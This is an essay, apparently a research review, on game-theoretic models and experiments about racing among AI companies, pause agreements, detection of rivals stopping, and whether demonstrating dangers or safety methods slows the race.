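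The other historical cases fit the model loosely. South Africa hid its atomic bombs and set off no race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite less than four months later. But the United States already had a satellite programme, so Washington did not need proof that satellites were possible. Sputnik raised the programme's priority, much as ChatGPT did for Google's chatbot.

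Knowing a rival's progress should reduce risk when the gap is wide, hostility is mild or luck matters a great deal, but increase it when hostile rivals are nearly level and a small lead is likely to win. Leading AI companies are nearly level and can follow one another's benchmark scores, so whether this knowledge makes their race riskier depends largely on whether a small lead is decisive.

### Recent work on racing and slowing down

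Other recent models consider the number of firms and doubt about the technology itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A proof of feasibility may have this effect if it draws new firms into the race, although they would probably also bring new money. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes uncertainty about whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is possible. Under this uncertainty, neither player can be sure of winning. Proof of feasibility would remove it, which might encourage a confident leader to race.

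In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move, contrary to the preregistered prediction. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind was less certain, since its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. In the experiment, a setback affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

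At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that make disaster more likely as they advance and cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out slowly, both may continue until disaster.

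Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. With very little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also slow down, or pause and resume later. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable system gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The months between finishing a model and releasing it would make restraint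 harder in this way.

### Showing the danger, or a way to avoid it

A public demonstration of AI's danger might persuade rivals to slow down if each believed that it would suffer in the disaster too. But a small accident doesn't make winning any less valuable, so it may do little to slow a race in which the winner takes everything.

A demonstration of a technology's dangers can also show what the technology can do. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with three times the predicted force and spread radiation over a much larger area than planned. A material the designers had thought inert had supplied much of the energy. Ord notes that this material then became a standard ingredient of American hydrogen bombs. Similarly, a company that shows its model breaking into computer networks warns the public and also shows competitors what they could build.

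Proof that a safety method works could be more useful. In the model with pauses, faster safety research makes holding back possible under more conditions, although racing can continue even when safety research nearly keeps pace with development. A method that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research gives firms more reason to race, but it may still reduce the total risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the rate of learning about safety as fixed and equal for everyone, so it leaves out safety breakthroughs.

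A leading AI company also has a better reason to publish a safety method than a way of making AI more capable, because a rival's disaster could harm the leader too. Rivals can copy the method without falling far behind if it takes little time or money. Some will be tempted to skip a method that takes a lot of either, but a government that has seen one company use it can require the others to do the same.
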